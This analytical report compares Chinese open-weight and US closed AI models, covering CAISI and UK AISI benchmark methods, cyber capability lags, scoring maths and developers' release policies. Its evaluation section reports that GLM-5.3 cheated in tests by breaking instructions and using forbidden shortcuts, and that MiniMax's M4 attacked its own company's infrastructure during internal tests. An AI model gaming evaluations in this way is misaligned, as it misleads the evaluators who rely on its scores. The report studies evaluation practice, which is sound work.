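where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability.

CAISI then stretches the scale so that 200 points multiply the odds by about three. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260:

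3^(460 / 200) ≈ 12.5

The factor of three is rounded. CAISI's later reports use a factor of ten per 400 points, which gives an odds ratio of 14. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio could plausibly be from about 11 to 18. Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it about three times V4's odds of success on a given task, although DeepSeek's figures had shown the two models as equal.

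A 14-fold difference in odds affects success rates far more on some tasks than on others. If V4 has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 61% chance. If V4 has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about a 99% chance, and a short test will hardly tell them apart. The mathematics contests contribute so little because all three models solved more than 90% of the problems, which left almost no room to show that one was better.

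The individual benchmarks also show differences smaller than 14-fold. The odds calculated from total scores differ by a factor of 4.5 on PortBench and 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified. This is partly because total scores include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, which dilute the difference on the remaining tasks.

CAISI converts scores into a lag in months by finding when the best American model had a similar score. V4's score was similar to GPT-5's, which gives a lag of eight months. The result depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, and CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only cyber test CAISI reported for V4. V4 did badly on both, and together they accounted for about two fifths of the total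 weight. Its 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate from a sample of the tasks. A reader interested mainly in science and mathematics could reasonably choose other weights and get a shorter lag.

The formula also simplifies by giving each model a single number for ability. V4 was as good as Opus 4.6 at mathematics but far behind it on PortBench, so its number is an average that may not match its performance on any particular kind of work.

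### GLM-5.2: near Opus 4.8, or near GPT-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The company called it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic ability at roughly half the running cost.

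CAISI published its results on 8 July. It agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That comparison covers everything CAISI tested, so it doesn't directly contradict Zhipu's claim, which was about coding. But on PortBench, which is a coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5, and CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6.

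GLM-5.2 came out six months after GPT-5.2, a shorter lag than V4's eight months. The difference is weak evidence that Chinese developers gained two months in the spring, because the tests had changed. ARC-AGI-2 does not appear in the July results, and CAISI had added a second current cyber benchmark. The two models were almost level on the tests they shared. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 73.6% for V4, and was two points lower on PortBench, well within the margin of error. It was clearly better only on the security puzzles, where it scored 39% against V4's 32%. V4 would probably also have looked less than eight months behind on the July tests.

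The July report also shows how much a small change in set-up can affect scores. For the mathematics contests, CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu that instructed the model to give an explanation, then an exact answer, then its confidence. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in CAISI's tests. Using it made the test fairer to GLM-5.2, but an outside tester who hadn't read Zhipu's model page might have reported a noticeably weaker model.

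### Kimi K3 and the cyber lag

In July the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyber tasks alone. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on the 23rd, reports that the way K3 was hosted limited the testers to a selection of their usual tests.

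The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks and gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack on known flaws in a web browser's software. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
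|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks taken to the highest level, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had managed six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success is weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-defended company. K3's position on the institutes' general cyber scale is also less certain than other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

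The institutes do not identify the models behind the American average, as Shen (2026) noted at the time in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, so readers can't work out from the 44-point gap how many months K3 was behind. The models must be stronger than the ones in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier, where the highest ExploitBench score was 57%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% in the earlier report to 24.4% in this one. CAISI had given a standard error of 0.9 points, so the change is larger than chance would normally produce, and some detail of the testing had probably changed. The change is small beside the gap to the American models, but it means that a three-point difference between models in separate reports is weak evidence that one is more capable.

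UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that month, estimates that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4–7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, on which GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, a longer exercise in which GLM-5.2 got as far as the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI gives the longer exercises less weight because it has far fewer of them.

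The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4. V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leader in cyber tasks even when it was new. A buyer or defence ministry interested specifically in DeepSeek should assume a longer lag for work that takes many steps.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. The two institutes work together, so their results aren't fully independent, but they reached the same result using largely different tests. The four-month figure is therefore fairly solid for shorter cyber tasks. The eight-month figure for V4 is a claim about a different model and a broader set of abilities.

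### Tests from August to December 2026

In June 2026, before the GLM-5.2 results came out, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause publishing its reviews while they put a new executive order into effect. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited the Journal's story and praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. CAISI still published both July assessments and another in September, but analysts who use these reports depend on the government's willingness to keep releasing them.

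The September report concerned GLM-5.3. Zhipu had announced the model in August, claiming a 50% improvement over GLM-5.2 on its own coding benchmark, which nobody outside the company could check. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Zhipu held the weights back for two weeks for safety work, used the same 700-billion-parameter base as before, and credited the gains to further training. Shared code libraries would have given little warning of gains made this way.

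This time the outside tests supported a large part of the developer's account. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it shared Mythos Preview's strength at building complete attacks without human help, five months after Anthropic announced that model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu's, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how closely a cheaper rival has caught up. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code.

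The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, concluded that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. A five-month lag is shorter than that, but UK AISI had already estimated 4 to 7 months in July, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer Epoch AI figure for GLM-5.3. The lag had not clearly shortened since the summer, but the ability that became freely available at the end of it had grown, because Mythos Preview was a much bigger step than the models before it.

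A private evaluation found a different problem with GLM-5.3's scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in tests by the company Irregular. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives full marks even if the model used a forbidden shortcut. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this, because the model can cheat during the test, so testers also have to read the record of what it did.

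Low scores can also mislead. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking material from the training data (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A poor result on a test like ExploitBench might then reflect that choice and reveal little about what the company could have built. Outsiders could not check the claim at first because the weights were not due for release until 4 November (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

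The model remained capable at other cyber tasks after the cuts. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with better defences than the older ones. UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while openly available ability had risen. Moonshot may have reduced the model's ability to write an attack from scratch much more than its ability to work through a network.

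### Why scores fall on unfamiliar tests

The usual explanation is contamination. SWE-Bench Verified takes its problems from 12 popular GitHub projects, whose public histories include the developers' actual repair for each fault. A model trained on GitHub data may have seen those repairs in training, and even a vague memory of which file the developers changed would save a lot of work. PortBench's tasks have never been public, so a model has to solve them without that help.

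CAISI's results fit this explanation, but they don't establish it. American developers also train on public code, so contamination can account for V4's larger gap on PortBench only if V4 gained more from it than GPT-5.5 did. CAISI reports no direct test of that, such as asking V4 to complete a repair from its first few lines. V4's good and bad results also don't split neatly between public and private tests, since its largest gap to GPT-5.5, 39 points, was on the security puzzles, which are public.

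American models show the same pattern. Between CAISI's May and July reports, Claude's score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 79% for Opus 4.6 to 87% for Opus 4.8, while its PortBench score stayed at about 60%. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but lost to it by 17 points on PortBench, which is held out. If a lower score on PortBench than on SWE-Bench proved contamination, Anthropic's models would be contaminated too. PortBench may instead measure something that OpenAI's models are unusually good at.

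A developer can also raise its scores without the model ever seeing the answers, by training it on large numbers of similar tasks. Training a model to fix bugs in well-known projects makes it better at fixing such bugs, but may do much less for its ability to rewrite a whole program in another language. The score reflects a real improvement but overstates the model's general ability at software engineering. Developers everywhere have an incentive to train for popular benchmarks in this way, because customers and journalists look at them. Choosing which results to publish adds to the overstatement. DeepSeek's two-month figure came from tests that DeepSeek had selected, and its technical report left out the three on which CAISI found V4 furthest behind.

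Distillation from a rival's model could have a similar effect. The new model becomes good at the kinds of question its developer asked the rival's model and learns less about everything else. Developers naturally ask about the subjects that customers want and benchmarks cover, so the new model can do better on standard tests than on unusual ones. As with borrowed weights, its scores also partly reflect another laboratory's work.

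The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this to K3, which had strong general scores and weak cyber ones. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic's services block advanced requests about attacking computers, so anyone copying Claude through them would collect many answers about programming but very few about attacks. The institutes had tested the American models with those blocks switched off. They might therefore have compared K3 with those models on the one subject it could have learned little about from Claude's outputs.

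K3's scores are poor evidence for this explanation, although the accusation behind it has official support. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' outputs. But a model several months behind in everything would also do worst where the leaders had improved most recently, and UK AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in cyber ability that April. GLM-5.3 is even harder to explain this way, because it reached roughly Mythos Preview's level at building attacks only weeks after K3's test. If Chinese models were held back because their developers couldn't copy from blocked services, Zhipu had somehow got round that limit. Zhipu said these skills emerged from its work on coding.

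The last explanation is the test set-up. In PortBench and the security puzzles, a model works as an agent, and a program called a scaffold passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI used the same simple scaffold for every model and gave each a budget of a million "weighted tokens" per task:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × distinct input + 0.02 × total input

If a model writes 500,000 tokens, reads 400,000 distinct ones, and takes in 10 million in total because it rereads its notes at each step, these count as 500,000, 92,000 and 200,000 towards its budget, or 792,000 altogether. Written tokens count by far the most, so a model that reasons at great length will complete fewer steps before its budget runs out. Giving every model the same limit is fair in one sense, but it favours concise models, and CAISI does not report how often V4 ran out.

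CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to differences in prompt, scaffold and budget. Chinese models can look stronger under a different set-up. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects, ranked GLM-5.2 fifth and GLM-5.3 second, behind Claude Fable 5. The GLM-5.3 result came from running the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. GLM-5.2's fifth place suggests that PortBench alone is a narrow basis for judging how well Chinese models write software, though it doesn't refute the model's 42% on that test.

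These causes can all operate at once, and the published results don't separate them. A better experiment would compare each model's scores on a public benchmark with its scores on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Lower scores on the new tasks would suggest contamination. PortBench differs from SWE-Bench Verified in its tasks as well as its secrecy, so comparing scores on the two can't isolate the effect of contamination.

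### Objections to the testers

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary responded to the first DeepSeek evaluation by announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Chinese developers have obvious reasons to distrust scores from a rival government that also chose which abilities to measure and will not let them see PortBench.

CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them according to the results. If so, that rules out the crudest kind of bias. But testers who already know that Chinese models are weak at long agent tasks could still commit in advance to a set with many such tasks. Having ARC-AGI-2 alone make up a whole domain is a defensible choice, but it is hard to call neutral. CAISI could strengthen its claim with little extra work by publishing the list of benchmarks and their weights before a model's release.

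The reproduced scores are better evidence because DeepSeek and Zhipu supplied the numbers that CAISI had to match. They show that CAISI ran the models properly, but not that its agent tests were fair. The matched scores were on GPQA-Diamond and AIME, which are sets of questions, while the disputed results came from a scaffold with a budget.

The secrecy of PortBench is harder to resolve. If CAISI published the tasks, they would soon end up in developers' training data and the test would lose its value. While they stay secret, nobody outside CAISI can check whether some are broken or happen to suit one company's models. CAISI has promised a detailed description. It could also let a body that neither government controls inspect the tasks in confidence, which would answer most of the objection.

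CAISI's record gives some reason to trust it, because it has published several results favorable to Chinese models. In December 2025 it scored another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at 93.1% on a set of mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5. Its first DeepSeek report had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but in May 2026 CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and it did not soften its conclusion about GLM-5.3.

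In their cyber tests, the institutes evaluated American closed models with the system-level safeguards off, in versions that the public can't use and that Chinese testers could not obtain. This is the right way to find out how capable the models are, but it means that outsiders can repeat only the Chinese half of the comparison, once the weights are out and if they have enough chips.

UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not look for the prompts and settings that work best for each one. V4-Pro also refused a few tasks, which the testers dealt with by asking again. Zhipu's mathematics prompt gives an idea of how much such adjustments can help, though a gain on contest problems may not carry over to cyber tasks. A determined attacker or a foreign ministry planning to use the model would look for better prompts and settings, so the lag that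 matters to a defender may be a little shorter than the 4 to 7 months UK AISI measured.

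## Kimi K3.1 Pro: estimating how many months a developer trails, and what unreleased models hide

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Other estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months, and much of that spread comes from differences in method. None of these figures includes unreleased models.

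### How Raschka got 93 days

Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on many models and combines the results. He took the day each open model's weights became public, then looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high:

lag on day t = t − T(s)

Here *s* is the open model's score and *T(s)* is the day a closed model first reached it.

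Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No open model beat Kimi over the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by one day each day between open releases because *t* increases while *s* and *T(s)* stay the same.

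A new open model with a higher score lowers the lag, because the closed frontier reached that score more recently. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. By 3 November it was about 194 days behind. The next day, K3.1 Pro cut Moonshot's lag to 64 days.

The table below gives Raschka's figures for five releases. Counting back from each release gives the date in the third column, and a well-known closed model came out on each of those dates.

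| Open-weight model | Lag at release | Closed models reached its score on | Closed model released that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days | 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |

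The closed frontier rises in steps, so a small difference in score can change the lag a lot. R1 matched o1-preview on this index, which gave a lag of 130 days. If R1 had scored a little higher, so that only the full o1 (released by OpenAI on 5 December 2024) matched it, the lag would have been about 46 days.

The lag also does not measure how far the leaders have moved since. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied the same look-back rule to an older Artificial Analysis index and warned that it gives the gap at a particular level of capability, not the distance to the absolute frontier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60, but GLM-5.2's lag would still have been 3.4 months if Fable 5 had scored 90. Raschka's 93 days likewise measure how long before Kimi a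 leading model had reached the same level. Moonshot may need more or less time than that to reach 368, the score of the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

### Tests, models and dates

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag at release show how much the choice of tests matters. It was 3.4 months behind on yaroslavvb's index and six months behind on CAISI's tests. UK AISI found it four months behind on short cyber tasks and seven months behind on a long simulated attack.

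Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar range from a single organisation. In May 2026 it put open models four months behind on a general index. In September they were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and in October GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Developers probably put less effort into furniture assembly than into the coding and science questions in general indexes, so a longer lag there is unsurprising.

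General indexes also depend on how their makers weight the tests. Artificial Analysis now combines nine evaluations in its main index. As Raschka explains, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. Mistral Large 4, a French model, scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 13.0 for science and 26.0 overall, so a lag based on its overall score would not describe either ability well.

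Artificial Analysis also replaces its tests as models master them, which changes its scores. The blogger datamager calls these resets deliberate, but they mean that scores from different versions can't be compared. Raschka therefore used the Progress Index, which keeps models from different years on one scale.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months for the leading open models since January. Applying Raschka's rule to one of those models, Kimi K2.6, gives a longer lag. Epoch AI gave K2.6, released on 20 April, a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind.

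Even that figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's error range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range more than eight months before K2.6 came out, and no closed model reached the top until GPT-5.5 Pro, three days after K2.6's release. On these numbers, K2.6 could have been eight months behind or not behind at all. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors in a test tend to push every model's score the same way, but an estimate to the nearest week still seems hard to defend.

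The choice of dates matters less, though it can still move a figure by weeks. Kimi K3's lag is 95 days if measured to 27 July, when its weights were due, and 84 if measured to its announcement. K3.1 Pro joined one of Arena's rankings on 24 October, 11 days before its weights came out, and using that earlier date would make its lag 53 days or less. To judge what outsiders can run, an analyst should use the date of the weights. The date when anyone could first try the model is better for judging what Moonshot could build.

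Press accounts tend to come out just after a launch, when the lag is shortest and most of the scores are the developer's own. Six days after K3's announcement, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Chow notes that the newspaper that published the article, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had made one of the new models. Raschka later put K3's lag at a little over three months.

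### Why a gap of 3% can be four months or more

In July 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reported that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed to 3%. Its September update, as described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and estimated the lag at 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the two figures are compatible.

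A difference in scores turns into time only when it is divided by the speed at which the leaders were improving:

lag ≈ difference in score ÷ points the frontier gained per month

GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later, scored 158.2, or 5.5% higher. The frontier was gaining about one point a month, so a one-point gap meant a lag of about a month. On the furniture test, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If they rose steadily, a model seven months behind would have trailed by about 36 points.

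Mozilla based its 4.4 months on measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has been growing exponentially. If it doubled every four months, a lag of 4.4 months would mean that the leading closed model could handle tasks about twice as long as the leading open model. "Half as capable at long tasks" and "3% behind" could then describe the same two models.

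Percentages are particularly misleading on Arena because only the gaps between scores mean anything. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one by leaderboard score. On scores of about 1,500, that is roughly 40 points, and by Arena's formula the American model should win about 56 votes in 100. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the same 40 points would become a lead of about 9%.

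The size of a point can also change between estimates from the same organisation. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models were three months, or about seven points, behind, and compared this to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 data, those two models are less than three points apart, so Epoch AI has evidently re-estimated the scores. The rise from seven points in 2025 to eight in 2026 therefore can't by itself show that open models fell further behind. The estimates in months, three and then four, are safer to compare.

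### Whether the gap is closing

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis argue that no single trend line fits. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each era starts when an American laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model. Others then work out the method, helped by distillation, and close the gap. By SemiAnalysis's measurements, the time open models take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each new era.

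They chose separate benchmarks for each era, and ran most of them themselves, to avoid tests that were far too hard for old models or nearly solved by new ones. For the early scaling era, they compared Meta's Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on benchmarks that included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. They ran the open models with the software and hardware in use when the models were released.

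Raschka's lags fit the cycle reasonably well. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind near the end of the scaling era. R1 was 130 days behind early in the reasoning era, and this year's two Kimi models brought the lag down from 95 days to 64.

The halving is less certain. Three eras give only two halvings, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste. Each era's first closed model is also an easier target than the current leader. If closed developers also improved faster, open developers could match that first model sooner in each era without getting any closer to the current leader.

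A straight line through past lags is a worse guide. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended such a line and projected that the gap would close around 3 December. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, but the 93-day lag he published on that date suggests that the trend had not held.

### Alibaba's closed models

All these estimates compare open models with closed ones. They don't compare China with the United States, because Chinese companies make closed models too. Alibaba, which leads Hugging Face in downloads, is the clearest example. People often read the estimates as a comparison of the two countries because most of the best open models are Chinese.

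In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, with about a trillion parameters. Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. Qwen 3.6 Plus followed on the same terms in March 2026. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max in April, but Epoch AI doesn't record how people could access it. Alibaba has meanwhile kept publishing smaller models. According to a 4 December TechNode headline, the company had just opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters, three billion of them active.

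An analyst who counted only files on Hugging Face would have missed Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Epoch AI scored Qwen3-Max at 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of a much smaller open Qwen model from two months earlier, probably because the open model was a reasoning version and Qwen3-Max was not. The Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored 150.2 and came out on the same day as Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6. On these figures, Alibaba's hosted models would have changed an analyst's view of Alibaba but would not have raised the highest Chinese score.

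That conclusion is only as reliable as the testing, and closed models can be harder to measure precisely. Epoch AI's error range for Qwen3-Max is nearly 20 points wide, about twice the usual width for the leading open models. Testing it on secret questions also means showing those questions to Alibaba.

### Signs of tighter release in China

During 2026 several Chinese developers began to withhold model weights or some of a model's abilities. Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot withheld K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

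DeepSeek went further on 3 December and set out rules for future releases. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Level in a given area | Condition for publishing weights |
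|---|---|
| Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of the company's risk limits, measures to reduce the risk, tests without safety filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

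TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek judges weights and hosted services separately, so it can offer a model through its website without ever publishing the weights. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but under this policy a model becomes harder to publish as it approaches the closed frontier in a dangerous area. If the company applies the policy strictly, its downloadable models will tend to understate its ability most when it has nearly caught up.

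The policy requires DeepSeek to explain in each model card which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. These explanations may give outsiders a new indication of how the company itself ranked the model against its rivals.

MiniMax, a start-up, has openly described a stronger model than the one it offers to the public. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company restricted some capabilities of its new 2.7-trillion-parameter model, M4, and will provide them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. MiniMax says that in its own tests M4 broke published cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and attacked the company's own infrastructure. Foreign testers can't check those results using the public version, so a low score from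 them would be weak evidence against MiniMax's account.

The government has moved more cautiously. In July, officials discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to sources quoted in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The same week, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought regulation might tighten as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. Xi Jinping then called for openness but also "security and controllability" in a speech on 17 July. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that Beijing wanted both and had not decided how to balance them.

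A draft rule followed on 16 October. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the rule would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

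Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt AI technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. This might give a developer with a finished model a reason to publish early. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft does not cover access through APIs. Foreign customers could then keep using a large Chinese model while foreign analysts lost access to its files, including the parameter count and architecture, and the chance to test it in private.

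Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights during the consultation, which ended on 15 November. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't shutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it can. The record up to early December supports that reading, since open releases continued and the clearest restrictions came from the companies.

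### American models that nobody outside can test

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. In November there was strong evidence that American laboratories had gone well beyond those scores. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. The sources said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

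The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. An index of released models does not include that system.

Released models therefore give only a lower bound on each side. Suppose Anthropic could do at least what Fable 5.2 can do, and Moonshot at least what K3.1 Pro can do. Either company could be any distance above its own bound, so the difference between the bounds could be too large or too small. In terms of time,

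true lag = public lag + *u* − *v*

where *u* is how long the American developer had the ability before releasing it, and *v* is how long the Chinese developer did.

Outsiders occasionally learn part of *u* or *v*. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it 117 days later, according to Epoch AI's data, although the released version may have differed. Moonshot was serving K3.1 Pro to users at least 11 days before it published the weights. If Anthropic held Fable 5.1 as long as OpenAI held o3, and Moonshot waited only those 11 days, the true lag would be 64 + 117 − 11 = 170 days. If Anthropic waited 30 days and Moonshot 60, the lag would be 64 + 30 − 60 = 34 days, and nobody outside the two companies knows which estimate is closer.

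It seems more likely that the public figures understate the American lead. The Axios account describes a large gap between public and internal models, and there is no comparable account of Moonshot or DeepSeek. But foreign reporters have fewer sources inside Chinese laboratories, so this absence is weak evidence. MiniMax's statement shows that Chinese developers also hold abilities back.

A published model sets a lower bound on its developer's capability only if the developer made the model and its scores aren't inflated. Whether Huawei made Pangu Pro MoE is still in dispute.

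If American companies kept their best models internal, publicly measured lags would become misleading. The closed frontier in Raschka's chart would stop rising, and each new Kimi or DeepSeek model would come closer to it. The lag could fall to zero while the true gap grew. DeepSeek's policy might then start to limit its releases, because the policy compares new models with closed ones available through an API. Its models would reach the most restricted level sooner, leaving less public evidence about both American and Chinese models.

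American developers have also slowed some of their private work. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic delayed training its next generation from November to January. Such delays could narrow the true gap months before any public index showed the change.

### What silence or a late release can mean

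How much an analyst can infer from a developer's silence depends on how likely the developer would be to publish a strong model if it had one. If a laboratory with a strong new model would publish it within six months 90% of the time, six months of silence is ten times as likely without such a model as with one. If new safety rules cut that rate to 50%, silence is only twice as likely. Six months of silence from DeepSeek was therefore stronger evidence in 2025 that it had no strong new model than it would be under the December policy.

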